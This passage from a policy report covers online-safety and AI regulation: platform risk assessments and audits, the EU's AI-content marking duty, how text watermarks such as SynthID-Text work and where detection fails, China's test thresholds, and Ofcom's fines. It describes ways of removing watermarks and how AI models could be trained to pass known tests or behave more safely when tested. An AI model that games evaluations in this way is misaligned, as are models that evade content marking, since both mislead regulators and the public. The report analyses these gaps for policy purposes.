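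British assessments are harder for outsiders to review because most are not public. Ofcom obtained 104 in 2025, 72 on illegal content and 32 on children, according to Katten's *New year, new risk assessment*. Ofcom's *Online Safety Risk Assessments* reports "notable issues" in how firms had assessed risks and kept records.

Molly Rose Foundation's *Risk assessments policy briefing* (2025) calls platforms' risk ratings "simply not credible". In an earlier study, the charity found that over 95% of the posts Instagram and TikTok recommended to a 15-year-old's account contained harmful material about suicide, self-harm or intense depression. That result may not be typical of teenagers' feeds. But in separate research, more than a third of 13- to 17-year-olds, and almost half of the girls, had seen content about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders on six of the largest sites in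 the previous week.

### Why auditors miss the gaps

The EU's auditors are supposed to catch such problems. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed the audits of the first 19 services. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of them. On systemic risk, the auditors mostly checked whether the service had a documented process, had linked each risk to a measure, and had paperwork that met the Act's formal requirements.

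Most of the auditors' opinions were positive, some with comments. The auditors of at least three services, AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment. They did not say that any particular feature should have had one, which would have required them to decide what counts as a critical impact. Albert attributes this caution partly to the lack of settled benchmarks, which leaves platforms largely free to set the standards for judging their own work.

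Auditors also declined to give an opinion on the risk duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which the Commission was already investigating. An industry group had advised this because the Commission might hold evidence the auditors had not seen. That reasoning has some logic, but declining to give an opinion removes the independent check where the Commission already suspects a problem.

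X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored the advice and was the only auditor to give negative opinions on risk management. It found basic gaps in how X had assessed the effects of its recommendation algorithms, moderation, advertising and use of data. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of data risks but failed to produce it. X then declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about the law. It hired another auditor, BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

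Even a willing auditor can miss a problem by looking at too few cases or the wrong ones. In *Doing Audits Right?*, Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) argue that auditors should examine samples of content chosen to suit each risk and judge them against the law. The EU's audit rules already provide for sampling and tests of algorithms, and require auditors to justify the size of a sample and how they chose it.

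With the image-editing tool, the chance of finding a harmful image depends on the sample size. If one edit in 1,000 produces a harmful image, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of *n* edits is 1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Edits checked | Chance of finding a harmful image |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

An auditor who checked 100 random edits would probably find nothing wrong. If the auditor checked 100 requests for sexualised images, about ten would have got past the filter. Finding requests for sexualised images takes some skill, because a search for words like "undress" would miss requests that use euphemisms.

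Sekwenz and colleagues also distinguish samples taken before moderation from samples taken after it. In the example, suppose 1% of requests sampled before the filter are harmful, and 0.1% of edits sampled after it are harmful. Comparing the two samples, we can infer that the filter stops about 90% of harmful requests. We couldn't infer this from the second sample alone, because the rate could also be 0.1% if the filter did nothing and few people asked for such images.

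An auditor who accepts the company's list of systems and samples only posts on the network will miss every image that users make with the tool and share elsewhere. A newer proposal, *Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026), would have assessors break a platform into its component systems before considering who each might harm. For each right at stake, they would record how the system interferes with it, whether that is justified, and how severe, lasting and reversible the effects are. An auditor could then follow the reasoning and challenge it. The researchers refined the method in three workshops with 4, 11 and 20 experts, using invented users, so it still needs a trial on a real platform's assessment.

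### When a regulator pushes back

Snapchat's case shows that a regulator can get a company to change its risk ratings. Ofcom (2026) reports telling 11 platforms in 2025 that it had serious concerns about their risk assessments. All 11 sent revised versions or more information. Snapchat's first revision of its illegal content assessment did not satisfy Ofcom, which thought the revision understated how likely illegal content was to appear on the service.

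Ofcom then told Snapchat that it was considering enforcement action. Snapchat agreed to revise the whole assessment and reconsider its rating for every harm. Ofcom gave it one last chance to comply through a formal process called compliance remediation, which none of the other ten platforms needed. Ofcom's enforcement director said the result was "material changes to its risk ratings across the board".

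Ofcom says Snapchat must now take a broad range of measures to match the new ratings. The ratings are not evidence that users are safer. When Ofcom announced the outcome in January 2026, it said it would examine the measures and how well they protected people.

Pressure has also worked in the EU. TikTok withdrew its TikTok Lite Rewards programme there after the Commission intervened, according to DSA Observatory's *DSA risk assessment reports* (2024). The programme rewarded people for using the app. Albert cites it as an example of what can happen when a platform overlooks the assessment required before a launch. Both companies gave way to a regulator that could penalise them, while X could replace its auditor, which had no such power.

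### Signs of a real assessment

A reader who has only the published report can still look for signs that the company did more than formally comply. Several of these signs are based on the faults Ofcom found in the first British risk assessments.

- The report lists every AI feature that users can reach through the service, whoever built it, and gives a reason for leaving any out.
- The company finished its assessment of a new feature before the launch, and updates it when the feature changes. Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety* lists updating assessments for new AI among the lessons of Ofcom's review.
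- The report gives numbers of harmful items as well as percentages, and says how the company measured them.
- A low rating comes with evidence that could have pointed the other way, such as the results of a serious attempt to misuse the feature. A lack of complaints is not enough. Ofcom expects firms to explain and support "low" and "negligible" ratings robustly, according to Wiggin's *What can we learn*.
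- The company considers whether its own design causes harm, as well as what malicious users might do. Ofcom found that firms often dealt with design only lightly, according to techUK's *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector*.
- The report names a senior person responsible for the assessment and says how the company will check that its measures work. techUK notes that many British assessments named nobody.
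- The assessment changed a decision. The company may have delayed a launch, dropped a feature or paid for a safeguard it had not planned. Ratings that stay the same from year to year while the service adds powerful AI tools are a bad sign, and X's ratings for illegal content did not change between its second and third reports.

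## Writing a technical requirement that can be tested

A prescriptive rule should be easier to check than a risk assessment, but only if the rule defines what counts as passing and someone outside the company can run the test. The EU's requirement to mark AI-made content shows how hard it is to meet both conditions.

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. Providers of generative AI systems must mark their systems' audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form and make sure people can detect that the content is AI-made. A four-month grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December. The law firm Paul Weiss gives a later date of 2 February 2027 for making different companies' watermark detectors work together. Under Article 50, people who use AI to make deepfakes must also disclose that the content is artificial.

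In guidelines published on 20 July, the European Commission (2026) explained that a mark nobody can read does not comply. The provider must also make a detector available that gives results a person can understand. Together, the mark and the detector must have four qualities:

- **Effective:** the detector finds the provider's marks, so that people can tell its AI content from other content.
- **Reliable:** the detector is accurate under normal conditions.
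- **Robust:** it remains accurate after common alterations and deliberate attacks.
- **Interoperable:** it works with other companies' systems.

The guidelines set no figures for any of these, such as how many marked items a detector may miss or how many human-made ones it may wrongly flag. Providers have to achieve the four qualities only as far as is technically feasible, taking account of cost and the state of the art. This keeps the rule from going out of date as watermarks improve. But a regulator that finds a detector misses 40% of marked texts would have to show that the company could have done better, much as it would under a duty of care.

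Applying the exceptions also requires judgement. Correcting grammar, translating a text or removing red-eye from a photo does not trigger the marking duty, while summarising a text or adding a person to a photo does. For changes between these, the Commission looks at whether the change affects the content's meaning, style or intent, and expects a case-by-case assessment.

The voluntary code on marking is easier to test against because providers that follow it add two kinds of mark that an inspector can look for. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, these are digitally signed metadata (information stored in the file alongside the content) and a watermark embedded in the content itself that people cannot perceive. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, enforcement against companies that sign the code will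 focus on whether they follow it.

### The position in 2025

Few image generators would have met that standard a year before the duty began. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used systems in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*. They generated at least two images with each system, one of a PhD student and one that was an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They searched the files for metadata, ran the available watermark detectors and read each provider's documentation.

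The study found machine-readable marks in 19 systems (38%), and five of those marked only some of their images. Twelve systems used metadata and eight used invisible watermarks. Only Google's Gemini used both. Metadata is the weaker method because anyone can remove it and social networks often strip it automatically when people share a picture.

Visible labels were rarer. Four systems (8%) always put one on the deepfake, and another five had labels that users could avoid, for example by paying for a subscription.

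Companies that ran their own models did much better on machine-readable marks, with eight out of ten using them. The marks often disappeared when another company built an app on the same model. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use open-source software with built-in invisible watermarking, but the researchers could not find the watermark in many apps that relied on those companies' models.

These figures are a baseline from before marking was compulsory. The researchers may have overcounted marked systems, because they accepted documentation of a mark even when they had no way to detect it, or undercounted them, because they could have missed watermarks that companies never disclosed. They published their detection software, so anyone can repeat much of the test now that the grace period has ended.

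A repeat of the audit should include companies that haven't signed the code's section on marking. By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed it, according to a list kept by the European Commission (2026). Of the ten companies in the audit that ran their own models, only OpenAI and Google were on the list. The other eight included Midjourney, Adobe, Runway, Stability AI and xAI. Companies that haven't signed may still comply in other ways, but a regulator can't use the code as a ready-made checklist for them.

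### How a text watermark works

Text is harder to watermark than a picture, which has millions of pixels in which to hide a mark, because every word is visible. SynthID-Text, which Google has used in Gemini since 2024, hides the mark in the model's choice of words. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that every Claude model released after 2 August would use a watermark based on the same approach.

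A simplified version works like this:

1. The model calculates how likely each possible next token is, as it would without a watermark.
2. It draws two candidates at random according to those probabilities.
3. A secret key, combined with the preceding tokens, gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1. The scores look random to anyone without the key.
4. The model writes the candidate with the higher score, choosing at random if they tie.

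The real system draws more candidates and runs several rounds, like a knockout tournament. Readers would not notice anything, because every candidate is a token the model could plausibly have produced next anyway.

The detector uses the same key to recalculate the scores and takes their average. Text without the watermark should average about 0.5. When the two candidates differ, at least one of them scores 1 three times out of four, so watermarked text averages 0.75 at those points. When the two candidates are the same token, the scores can't affect the choice, so the average stays at 0.5. If the candidates match with probability *p*, the overall average is 0.5 + (1 − *p*)/4.

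This explains why predictable text is hard to detect. Suppose the two draws agree 80% of the time in prose and 98% of the time in computer code (invented figures). The averages are then 0.55 for prose and 0.505 for code. Chance variation in the average shrinks as the text gets longer, so a long passage of prose eventually stands out, but code hardly does. The table shows how often a detector would catch watermarked text if it wrongly flagged 1% of unwatermarked text.

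| Length in tokens | Prose caught | Code caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 1.3% |
| 400 | 37% | 1.7% |
| 1,600 | 95% | 2.7% |

### Testing SynthID-Text

After Anthropic's announcement, some users complained that the watermark would make Claude's writing worse, especially its code. Nemecek and colleagues tested this in September 2026. They could not switch off the watermark in Claude or Gemini for comparison, so they ran Google's published version on two smaller models that anyone can download, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

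For each of 500 prompts, the researchers generated one answer with the watermark and two without. The two unwatermarked answers differed only in the random numbers used to generate them, so comparing them showed how much answers vary without the watermark. They did the same for 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each.

| Result | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarked prose preferred by an AI judge (0.5 = no difference) | 0.501 | 0.515 |
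| Code that passed its tests, with watermark | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Code that passed its tests, without watermark | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Watermarked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| Detector's separation on code (0.5 = chance) | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The effect on prose was no larger than that of changing the random numbers. On code, Llama's correctness fell by about three percentage points, while Gemma's did not fall measurably. So the complaint about code had some basis for Llama, though the loss was small.

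Detection was a bigger problem. The detector did little better than chance on code, partly because the samples were short and partly because code leaves the model few choices. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark.

Nemecek and colleagues treated this as a possible failure to meet Article 50 because they assumed the duty covers code. The Commission's guidelines, however, exclude source code, single words and captions. They do not exclude short factual answers in ordinary sentences, which have the same weakness. A company could watermark all such answers and still be unable to detect many of them.

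Even on prose, a detector's errors can lead to false accusations. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays of 400 tokens, of which 500 carry the watermark. At roughly the rates in these tests, the detector would catch about 285 of them and wrongly flag 95 of the other 9,500. A quarter of the students it flagged would have done nothing wrong. Edited text can also carry the watermark, so some of the other 285 students might have written their own essays and asked a model to tidy the wording. These tests used a basic detector, and Google also distributes a trained one, so a company's own tool may do better.

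### What outsiders cannot check

These tests measured the published method, and nobody outside Anthropic or Google can repeat them on the systems people use, partly because outsiders lack access. They would need matched answers from the same model with and without the watermark, and a detector that returns a score instead of only a verdict. Anthropic has promised a public detection service, but Anthropic will decide who may use it and what threshold counts as a positive result.

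Outsiders also don't know how companies set their watermarks. A company has good reason to switch its watermark off for very predictable text, because the watermark has little effect there and can damage code. No company has disclosed whether it does this, or for how much of its output.

The hardest question is whether a watermark could identify the user. Anthropic says that its watermark carries no identifying information, and the published method contains none. But a company could give each customer a different secret key and later trace a text to a customer by checking which key matched. The text would look the same to outsiders, so only an audit of the keys could show whether a company does this, and no body has been accredited to carry one out.

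Anthropic gave an assurance that the watermark adds no hidden characters or extra tokens. Outsiders could test this on Claude itself, and it held up. That does not prove Anthropic's other assurances, but it suggests that testing can confirm a company's claims as well as disprove them.

### China's pass marks

China has gone further than the EU in setting numerical targets. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, sets pass thresholds for a model's training data and answers. A national standard on the same subject followed in 2025. The table lists the 2024 thresholds and the number of failures each allows at the minimum sample size.

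| What the tester samples | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable | 160 |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 15 |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 15 |

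The last row is a sensible addition, because without it a model could pass by refusing everything.

But an average can hide a serious weakness. The question bank must have at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, but some risks, including harm to people's physical or mental health, need only 20 questions each. A random sample of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 would contain about ten questions on each of these risks. A model could answer all ten badly and use only a tenth of its permitted failures. A separate pass mark for each serious risk would prevent this, but would need more questions per risk to be reliable.

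Repeating the test also makes it easier to pass. A model that answers 12% of risky questions badly has about a 3% chance of passing with 1,000 random questions. If the company can try ten times with fresh samples and report the best result, that chance rises to about 25%. The standard lets companies assess their own models or hire someone else to do it, so a regulator would want to see every attempt.

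### Ways round a rule

A company can tune its product to pass a test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. Their software recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions with portable equipment while driving the cars on ordinary roads. A chatbot company that knows the test questions could do something similar without special software, by training its model on those questions until it passes.

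A company can also decide that a rule does not apply to it. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, a test the city's rules define narrowly. The employer largely decides whether its tool meets this test.

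For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider could not tell whether the other employers were breaking the law, had decided that it did not cover them, or did not use such tools at all.

The city did little to check compliance. The Office of the New York State Comptroller (2025) reported in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Requiring employers to declare in writing that they use no covered tool, with a penalty for false declarations, would at least make their silence easier to interpret.

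Local Law 144 also allows compliance in form only. The auditor compares how often a tool selects people from different groups, but the law sets no minimum result. If a tool selects 40% of men and 10% of women, the employer can publish those figures and keep using it without breaking this law, though other laws against discrimination still apply. Similarly, a company might meet the wording of a marking rule with metadata that is lost when someone shares the picture, which is one reason the EU also requires robustness.

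Users can also get round rules. Britain's age checks for pornography apply to people in the UK, but a virtual private network (VPN) can make a user appear to be in another country. Ofcom's *Online Nation 2025* put daily use of VPN apps at about 650,000 people before wider checks began in July 2025. Daily use peaked at more than 1.4 million in mid-August and fell to about 900,000 by November. These figures do not show how many of the new users were children. Many were probably adults who did not want to hand over identification.

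Some people respond to age checks by moving to a site that ignores the law. Lang, Listyg, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, studied Google searches in US states that had introduced age checks. Searches for the largest complying site fell by 51%, while searches for the largest non-complying site rose by 48% and searches for VPNs rose by 24%. An inspector who tested only the complying site would have found that the rule worked and missed this shift.

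Text watermarks have the same weakness. They mostly survive light editing, but rewriting a passage with another model greatly weakens the signal, and translation can remove it. They are more useful for catching careless copying than deliberate deception. A tool advertised on the software site GitHub as removing Claude's watermark gained more than 10,000 endorsements within a week, although its maker had published no evidence that it worked.

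### California's chatbot law

California's SB 243 contains some requirements that anyone can check and others that only the operator can. The table sorts the main ones.

| Requirement | What an outsider can check | What only the operator knows |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that the chatbot is AI if they might think it human | Whether the notice appears | Little |
| Remind known minors every three hours | Whether a test account gets the reminder | Which real users it knows to be minors |
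| Keep a protocol on suicide and self-harm, and publish its details | Whether it is on the website, and how the chatbot replies to test messages | How often it fails in real conversations |
| Take reasonable measures against sexual images for minors | Whether test requests succeed | What it tried and what it rejected |
| Report yearly on crisis referrals, from July 2027 | The published number | How many users needed a referral |

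An operator that avoids learning its users' ages would have to send fewer three-hour reminders, although this requirement looks the simplest. A tester would also have to find out whether closing the app for a minute restarts the three-hour count.

The EU's approach to reminders is looser. The European Commission considers one prominent notice before the first interaction enough in most cases, but thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary for AI companions, whose users may become attached to them. It sets no interval, so a company can adapt the reminders to its users, but a parent can't check whether the company has complied by timing them.

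The yearly count of referrals will be hard to interpret. If an operator reports 2,000 referrals one year and 4,000 the next, its chatbot may have become better at recognising distress, more users may have been in distress, or the operator may have gained users. Reporting the number of users alongside the count would help. A test with a fixed set of simulated conversations would also help, because the tester would know how many of them should lead to a referral.

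### Making a rule harder to game

Outside access would do most to improve the rules on marking. Nemecek and colleagues want companies to release matched outputs, provide detectors that return scores and disclose their settings, including how much text they leave unmarked. A company could do all of this alone. Audits of secret keys, a shared test method and a common way to query every company's detector would need an institution to organise them. Under the amended AI Act, the Commission may set common rules if it finds the marking code inadequate, but it has already judged the code adequate.

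Tests should also change over time. A regulator can keep some questions secret, replace them regularly and run the tests through ordinary accounts that the company cannot link to the regulator. China's standard calls for monthly updates to the question bank, which helps less when the company writes the questions itself. Changing every question would make it impossible to compare one year's results with the next, so a tester might keep a fifth of the questions fixed and watch for models that do suspiciously well on those.

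Finally, the law should state the rule's purpose. US law separately banned "defeat devices", parts designed to bypass emission controls, so regulators did not have to argue that Volkswagen's cars had passed the test but violated its purpose. A law on AI could likewise ban providers from making a system behave more safely when it detects a test. The Commission already uses Article 50's purpose, helping people tell AI content from other content, to decide what the marking duty covers. Relying on purpose brings back some of the uncertainty of a duty of care, but a legislator could limit the ban to deliberate evasion, so that firms that passed honestly would face little legal risk.

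## Investigating, fining and collecting

By 6 October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers under the Online Safety Act, totalling over £7 million. Only two providers had paid, contributing £135,000, or about 2% of the total. Griffiths gave these figures in the letter suggesting an emergency power for Ofcom. On 30 November Ofcom imposed another £875,000 in fines, according to Ferguson (2026) in *Ofcom issues a further £875,000 of fines to four porn companies*.

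Ofcom does not disclose who has paid. Its *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a reply to a member of the public, explains that the law forbids Ofcom to release such information about particular businesses. But the published amounts strongly suggest that Itai Tech and First Time Videos paid, because they are the only two providers that owed exactly £135,000 between them. Itai Tech, which ran an AI nudification site, owed £55,000, and First Time Videos, which owns the pornography site FTVGirls, owed £80,000.

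### What the fines were for

The table sorts the fines up to October by the requirement each provider breached. It leaves out daily penalties and a small fine on the image host Im.ge, so its total is slightly lower than Ofcom's.

| Provider | Age checks | Information requests | Other duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8579 LLC | £1,350,000 | £50,000 | |
| AVS Group | £1,000,000 | £50,000 | |
| Kick Online Entertainment | £800,000 | £30,000 | |
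| Provider of Xgroovy | £700,000 | £30,000 | |
| Provider of Fapello | £600,000 | £30,000 | |
| Youngtek Solutions | £500,000 | £100,000 | |
| 4chan | £450,000 | £20,000 | £70,000 |
| First Time Videos | £80,000 | | |
| Itai Tech | £50,000 | £5,000 | |
| Provider of a suicide forum | | | £950,000 |
| **Total** | **£5,530,000** | **£315,000** | **£1,020,000** |

Missing or weak age checks account for 81% of the value of Ofcom's fines, and ignored requests for information for another 5%. Ofcom has therefore fined firms mainly under the most rule-like parts of the Act. These breaches are comparatively easy to prove, because anyone can visit a site and see whether it asks for proof of age, and Ofcom knows whether a firm has answered its requests. Ofcom (2026) fined 8579 LLC for having no age checks at all, so it did not have to decide how accurate a check must be. AVS Group's case needed more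 judgement, because Ofcom (2025) faulted the company for lacking "robust" checks.

Legally, some of these fines enforce a duty of care. Antoniou (2026) notes that Kick was fined £800,000 for breaching section 12, which contains the broad duties to protect children. But Ofcom relied on a specific requirement in that section to use highly effective age assurance where a service allows pornography.

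The fines for other duties also involved fairly clear breaches. According to Ofcom's *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography* (2026), the message board 4chan was fined £50,000 for not assessing the risk of illegal content and £20,000 for omitting required information from its terms of service. The suicide forum received a single penalty for failures in its risk assessment, safety measures, terms and complaints procedures. Ofcom (2026) found that the forum's provider had pinned or reposted many of the illegal posts. None of the fines in the table was imposed on a firm that had seriously tried to assess its risks but got them wrong.

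In April 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into the provider of Teen-Chat, a chat service for teenagers, which could lead to such a fine. The provider had submitted a risk assessment and changed some of the service's features, but Ofcom's *Investigation into the provider of Teen-Chat* (2026) reports that the regulator still had serious concerns about grooming.

The illegal-content duties began in March 2025, four months before most of the age-check duties, yet they have led to far fewer fines. Ofcom's priorities partly explain the difference, since it began investigating dozens of pornography sites within days of the July age-check deadline.

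The number of fines also understates how much Ofcom has used the broader duties. Snapchat redid its risk assessment under threat of enforcement, and ten other platforms revised theirs or sent more information, all without a fine. Ofcom's *Online Safety Industry Bulletin March 2026* (2026) reports that Ofcom closed some investigations because providers took steps to leave the UK market. Most fines have been for breaches of rule-like provisions, but Ofcom has enforced the risk-assessment duty mostly through negotiation.

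### Small firms and foreign debts

None of the 11 providers is a major social network or AI developer. Griffiths says much of Ofcom's early enforcement focused on smaller services that posed specific risks, most of them overseas. Some still had large audiences, such as AVS Group, whose 18 sites had millions of monthly UK visitors. Larger companies are now under investigation, including X since January 2026. In September, Ofcom (2026) opened a case on age checks at Aylo, which runs Pornhub.

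Ofcom has imposed much larger fines under its older powers. In July 2026 it fined Virgin Media £28 million, about four times the total of its Online Safety Act fines to October, for making it hard to cancel contracts. It applied a broad telecoms rule that, according to Advanced Television's *Ofcom fines Virgin Media £28m for preventing contract cancellations* (2026), forbids procedures that discourage customers from leaving. Ofcom investigated how call agents had treated customers over more than two and a half years and concluded that they had probably mishandled millions of calls. So a broad standard can support a large fine when the regulator can get good records, though Ofcom has regulated telecoms for much longer than online safety.

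Collecting a fine is fairly simple if the company has assets in the UK. Ofcom gets a court judgment for the debt and can then send bailiffs. If the assets are abroad, Ofcom has to find them and identify people it can serve with papers, and the foreign court may not recognise the British judgment. Griffiths says that some providers have deliberately incorporated in places where company registers reveal little. He expects bigger firms to be more likely to pay.

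4chan is openly refusing to pay, according to Help Net Security's *4chan shrugs off UK regulator, refuses to pay £520,000 in fines*. It has also sued Ofcom in a US federal court. In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026), 4chan's lawyer quotes the court as observing that Ofcom would probably have to enforce any judgment in the United States, where 4chan could seek the protection of American courts. The remark was not part of the court's ruling, so it does not settle whether Ofcom could collect. But Ofcom's chief executive, Dame Melanie Dawes, told MPs in October that if foreign courts obstructed Ofcom, it would at some point have to accept that it could not recover the money.

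### The cases on AI services

In November 2025 Ofcom (2025) fined Itai Tech £50,000 because its nudification site, Undress.cc, had no effective age checks, and £5,000 for not complying with an information request. The company had blocked UK users soon after the investigation began, and Ofcom took that into account when it set the fine.

The age-check fine addressed children's access to the site, not what adults could do there to the people in the photographs. The block protected potential victims in Britain better than age checks would have, although people in other countries could still upload photographs of them.

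Novi's case also concerns age checks. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into the company's companion chatbot, which had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide and between 100,000 and 300,000 in the UK. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* (2026) identifies the service as Joi.com and adds that Ofcom is also examining whether Novi properly assessed if children were likely to use it. By early October Ofcom had fined 11 providers, but not Novi.

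Both cases depend on the services being able to produce pornography, so neither addresses how a chatbot talks to a child. Ofcom's investigation of X over Grok goes further by examining whether X assessed and reduced the risk of illegal images.

### How unpaid fines weaken deterrence

Suppose a pornography site would earn an extra £400,000 by letting UK visitors in without age checks, but would run a 60% risk of a £1 million fine. If it always paid its fines, it would pay an average of £600,000, more than it earned by breaking the law, so it would do better to comply. The table shows how this changes as the chance that it pays the fine falls. All the figures except the 2% are invented.

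| Chance that the site pays | Average cost of breaking the law | Fine needed to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | £600,000 | £0.7 million |
| 50% | £300,000 | £1.3 million |
| 2% | £12,000 | £33 million |

At 2%, the site gains £388,000 on average by ignoring the law. Raising the fine would not solve the problem, because the £33 million needed is above the £18 million maximum for a small company, and better collection would help far more.

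The 2% figure probably makes the Act look weaker than it is. Ofcom is still pursuing the unpaid fines, and some sites have complied without paying. Youngtek broke the age-check duty for about two months in 2025 but had added checks before Ofcom fined it the following May (Ofcom, 2026). Kick added them after Ofcom's provisional decision, and Ofcom (2026) reported in September that Xgroovy had added them too. These companies may have wanted to avoid a block that would lose them their UK visitors.

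### Blocking a service

Ofcom needs a court order to block a service. It can ask a court for what it calls business disruption measures. The court can then order payment firms or advertisers to stop working with the service, or order internet service providers to block access to it from the UK. Ofcom normally has to prove that the service is still breaking the law.

Ofcom took more than a year to fine the suicide forum. It opened the case in April 2025, as its first investigation of a service under the Act. In July the forum blocked visitors with UK internet addresses. In November the charity Samaritans found a copy of the site (a mirror site) that was open to people in the UK, and the forum later took it down. Ofcom issued its provisional decision in February 2026 and the £950,000 fine in May. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum* (2025), registered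 UK users could still get in without a VPN when the fine was issued, so the breach was continuing. Ofcom gave the provider until 28 May to comply and prepared to apply for a court order.

Ofcom never got the order. On 20 July it announced that the forum was now blocking people in the UK and that it had exhausted its legal options. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK watchdog's online suicide forum enforcement hits jurisdictional limits*, reports that the forum's own block kept out most UK users and so left Ofcom no basis to apply for the order. Ofcom said its enforcement had led to the block, but the forum could lift it at any time, and Ofcom would then have to show a new breach.

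More than 15 months had passed since the investigation opened. Ofcom cites reports linking the forum to over 130 deaths in the UK. Molly Rose Foundation's *Ofcom fines online suicide forum £950,000* puts the number at at least 164 and says that more people died while the investigation "dragged on".

The fine also ruled out prosecution. Some breaches of the Act can lead to criminal charges, but not once Ofcom has imposed a fine or a court has granted a blocking order. Ofcom therefore has to choose between fining and prosecuting a provider before it knows whether the provider would pay a fine.

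In his letter, Griffiths suggested several changes to the blocking powers.

| Obstacle now | Change Ofcom suggests |
|---|---|
| The service must still be in breach | Let a court make an order in advance against a service that has withdrawn but could easily return |
| Not paying a fine is not enough for an order | Allow an order for non-payment alone |
| An urgent interim order takes almost as much evidence as a full one | Require only grounds to suspect a breach, if the case is urgent and the public could suffer serious harm |
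| It is unclear whether an order can be extended to mirror sites without returning to court | State that it can |

An order blocking a site for non-payment would give it more reason to pay. If the site earns £1.5 million a year from UK visitors, a block lasting more than eight months would cost it more than a £1 million fine (these figures are also invented). The order would not affect a company that had already left the UK for good.

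These changes would also make it easier to block lawful material, such as legal discussions, because a block cuts off everything on a site. An order for non-payment could block a site that had already fixed the original problem. Lowering the evidence needed for an interim order would mean blocking some sites that later turn out to have complied. The case for acting on suspicion is strongest where people may die during the investigation, and weak where the dispute is over non-payment. Even with all four changes, Ofcom would still have to go to court, which Griffiths says prevents particularly fast action, so he separately suggests an emergency power.

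### The large firms go to court

Small firms have often ignored Ofcom's requests for information, while Meta, TikTok and X challenged theirs in court. In February 2026 Ofcom demanded detailed figures on the three companies' content moderation, including how many users had encountered harmful content, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026). Without these figures, Ofcom would find it hard to judge whether the companies were meeting their broader duties.

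The High Court rejected the challenge on 30 October. Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026) lists five grounds and nine legal issues in the case. The companies argued, among other things, that the Act did not allow these demands and that Ofcom had made up its mind in advance. They also failed to show that the demands were disproportionately burdensome, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*.

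The judgment strengthens Ofcom's power to get evidence, but it took about eight months just to establish that Ofcom could ask for these figures. A large company fined for an inadequate risk assessment would have more to argue about and more money at stake. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026), Sir Ian Cheshire told MPs that Ofcom would not take "stupid" risks in key legal cases. Smith reports that some of the Act's supporters already think Ofcom is too risk-averse. But losing an early case on what counts as a suitable assessment could weaken the risk assessment duty for every other service.

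### The EU's first fine

The European Commission has also had quicker results with specific provisions. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. It found that X had misled users about which accounts were verified by selling blue ticks, kept an inadequate archive of advertisements, and obstructed researchers' access to public data. The archive and researcher access requirements are fairly specific. The ban on deceptive design, which the blue tick breached, is broader, but the Commission could examine the tick without access to X's internal records.

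The Commission fined X about £100 million, roughly 14 times the total fines Ofcom had imposed under the Online Safety Act by October 2026. The fine came two years after the investigation opened. The same investigation covered X's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission was still working on that part in January 2026, when it widened the case.

X has since agreed to change some of its practices, and the Commission approved X's plan for complying in July 2026 (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026). X has also asked the EU's courts to overturn the fine, and the US government has announced that it will join the case on X's side (Law360, *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*). TikTok avoided a fine over its own advertising archive by making binding commitments, which the Commission accepted on the day it fined X.

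The Commission's case on TikTok's design is a better test of the risk duties. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how features such as endless scrolling and autoplay could harm users, including children, and that its screen-time tools did too little to reduce the risk. TikTok's app plainly has these features, so the dispute is about how much harm they do and what would be a reasonable response. The Commission has to answer those questions with evidence about users' behaviour, much of which TikTok holds.

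### Enforcing a deadline

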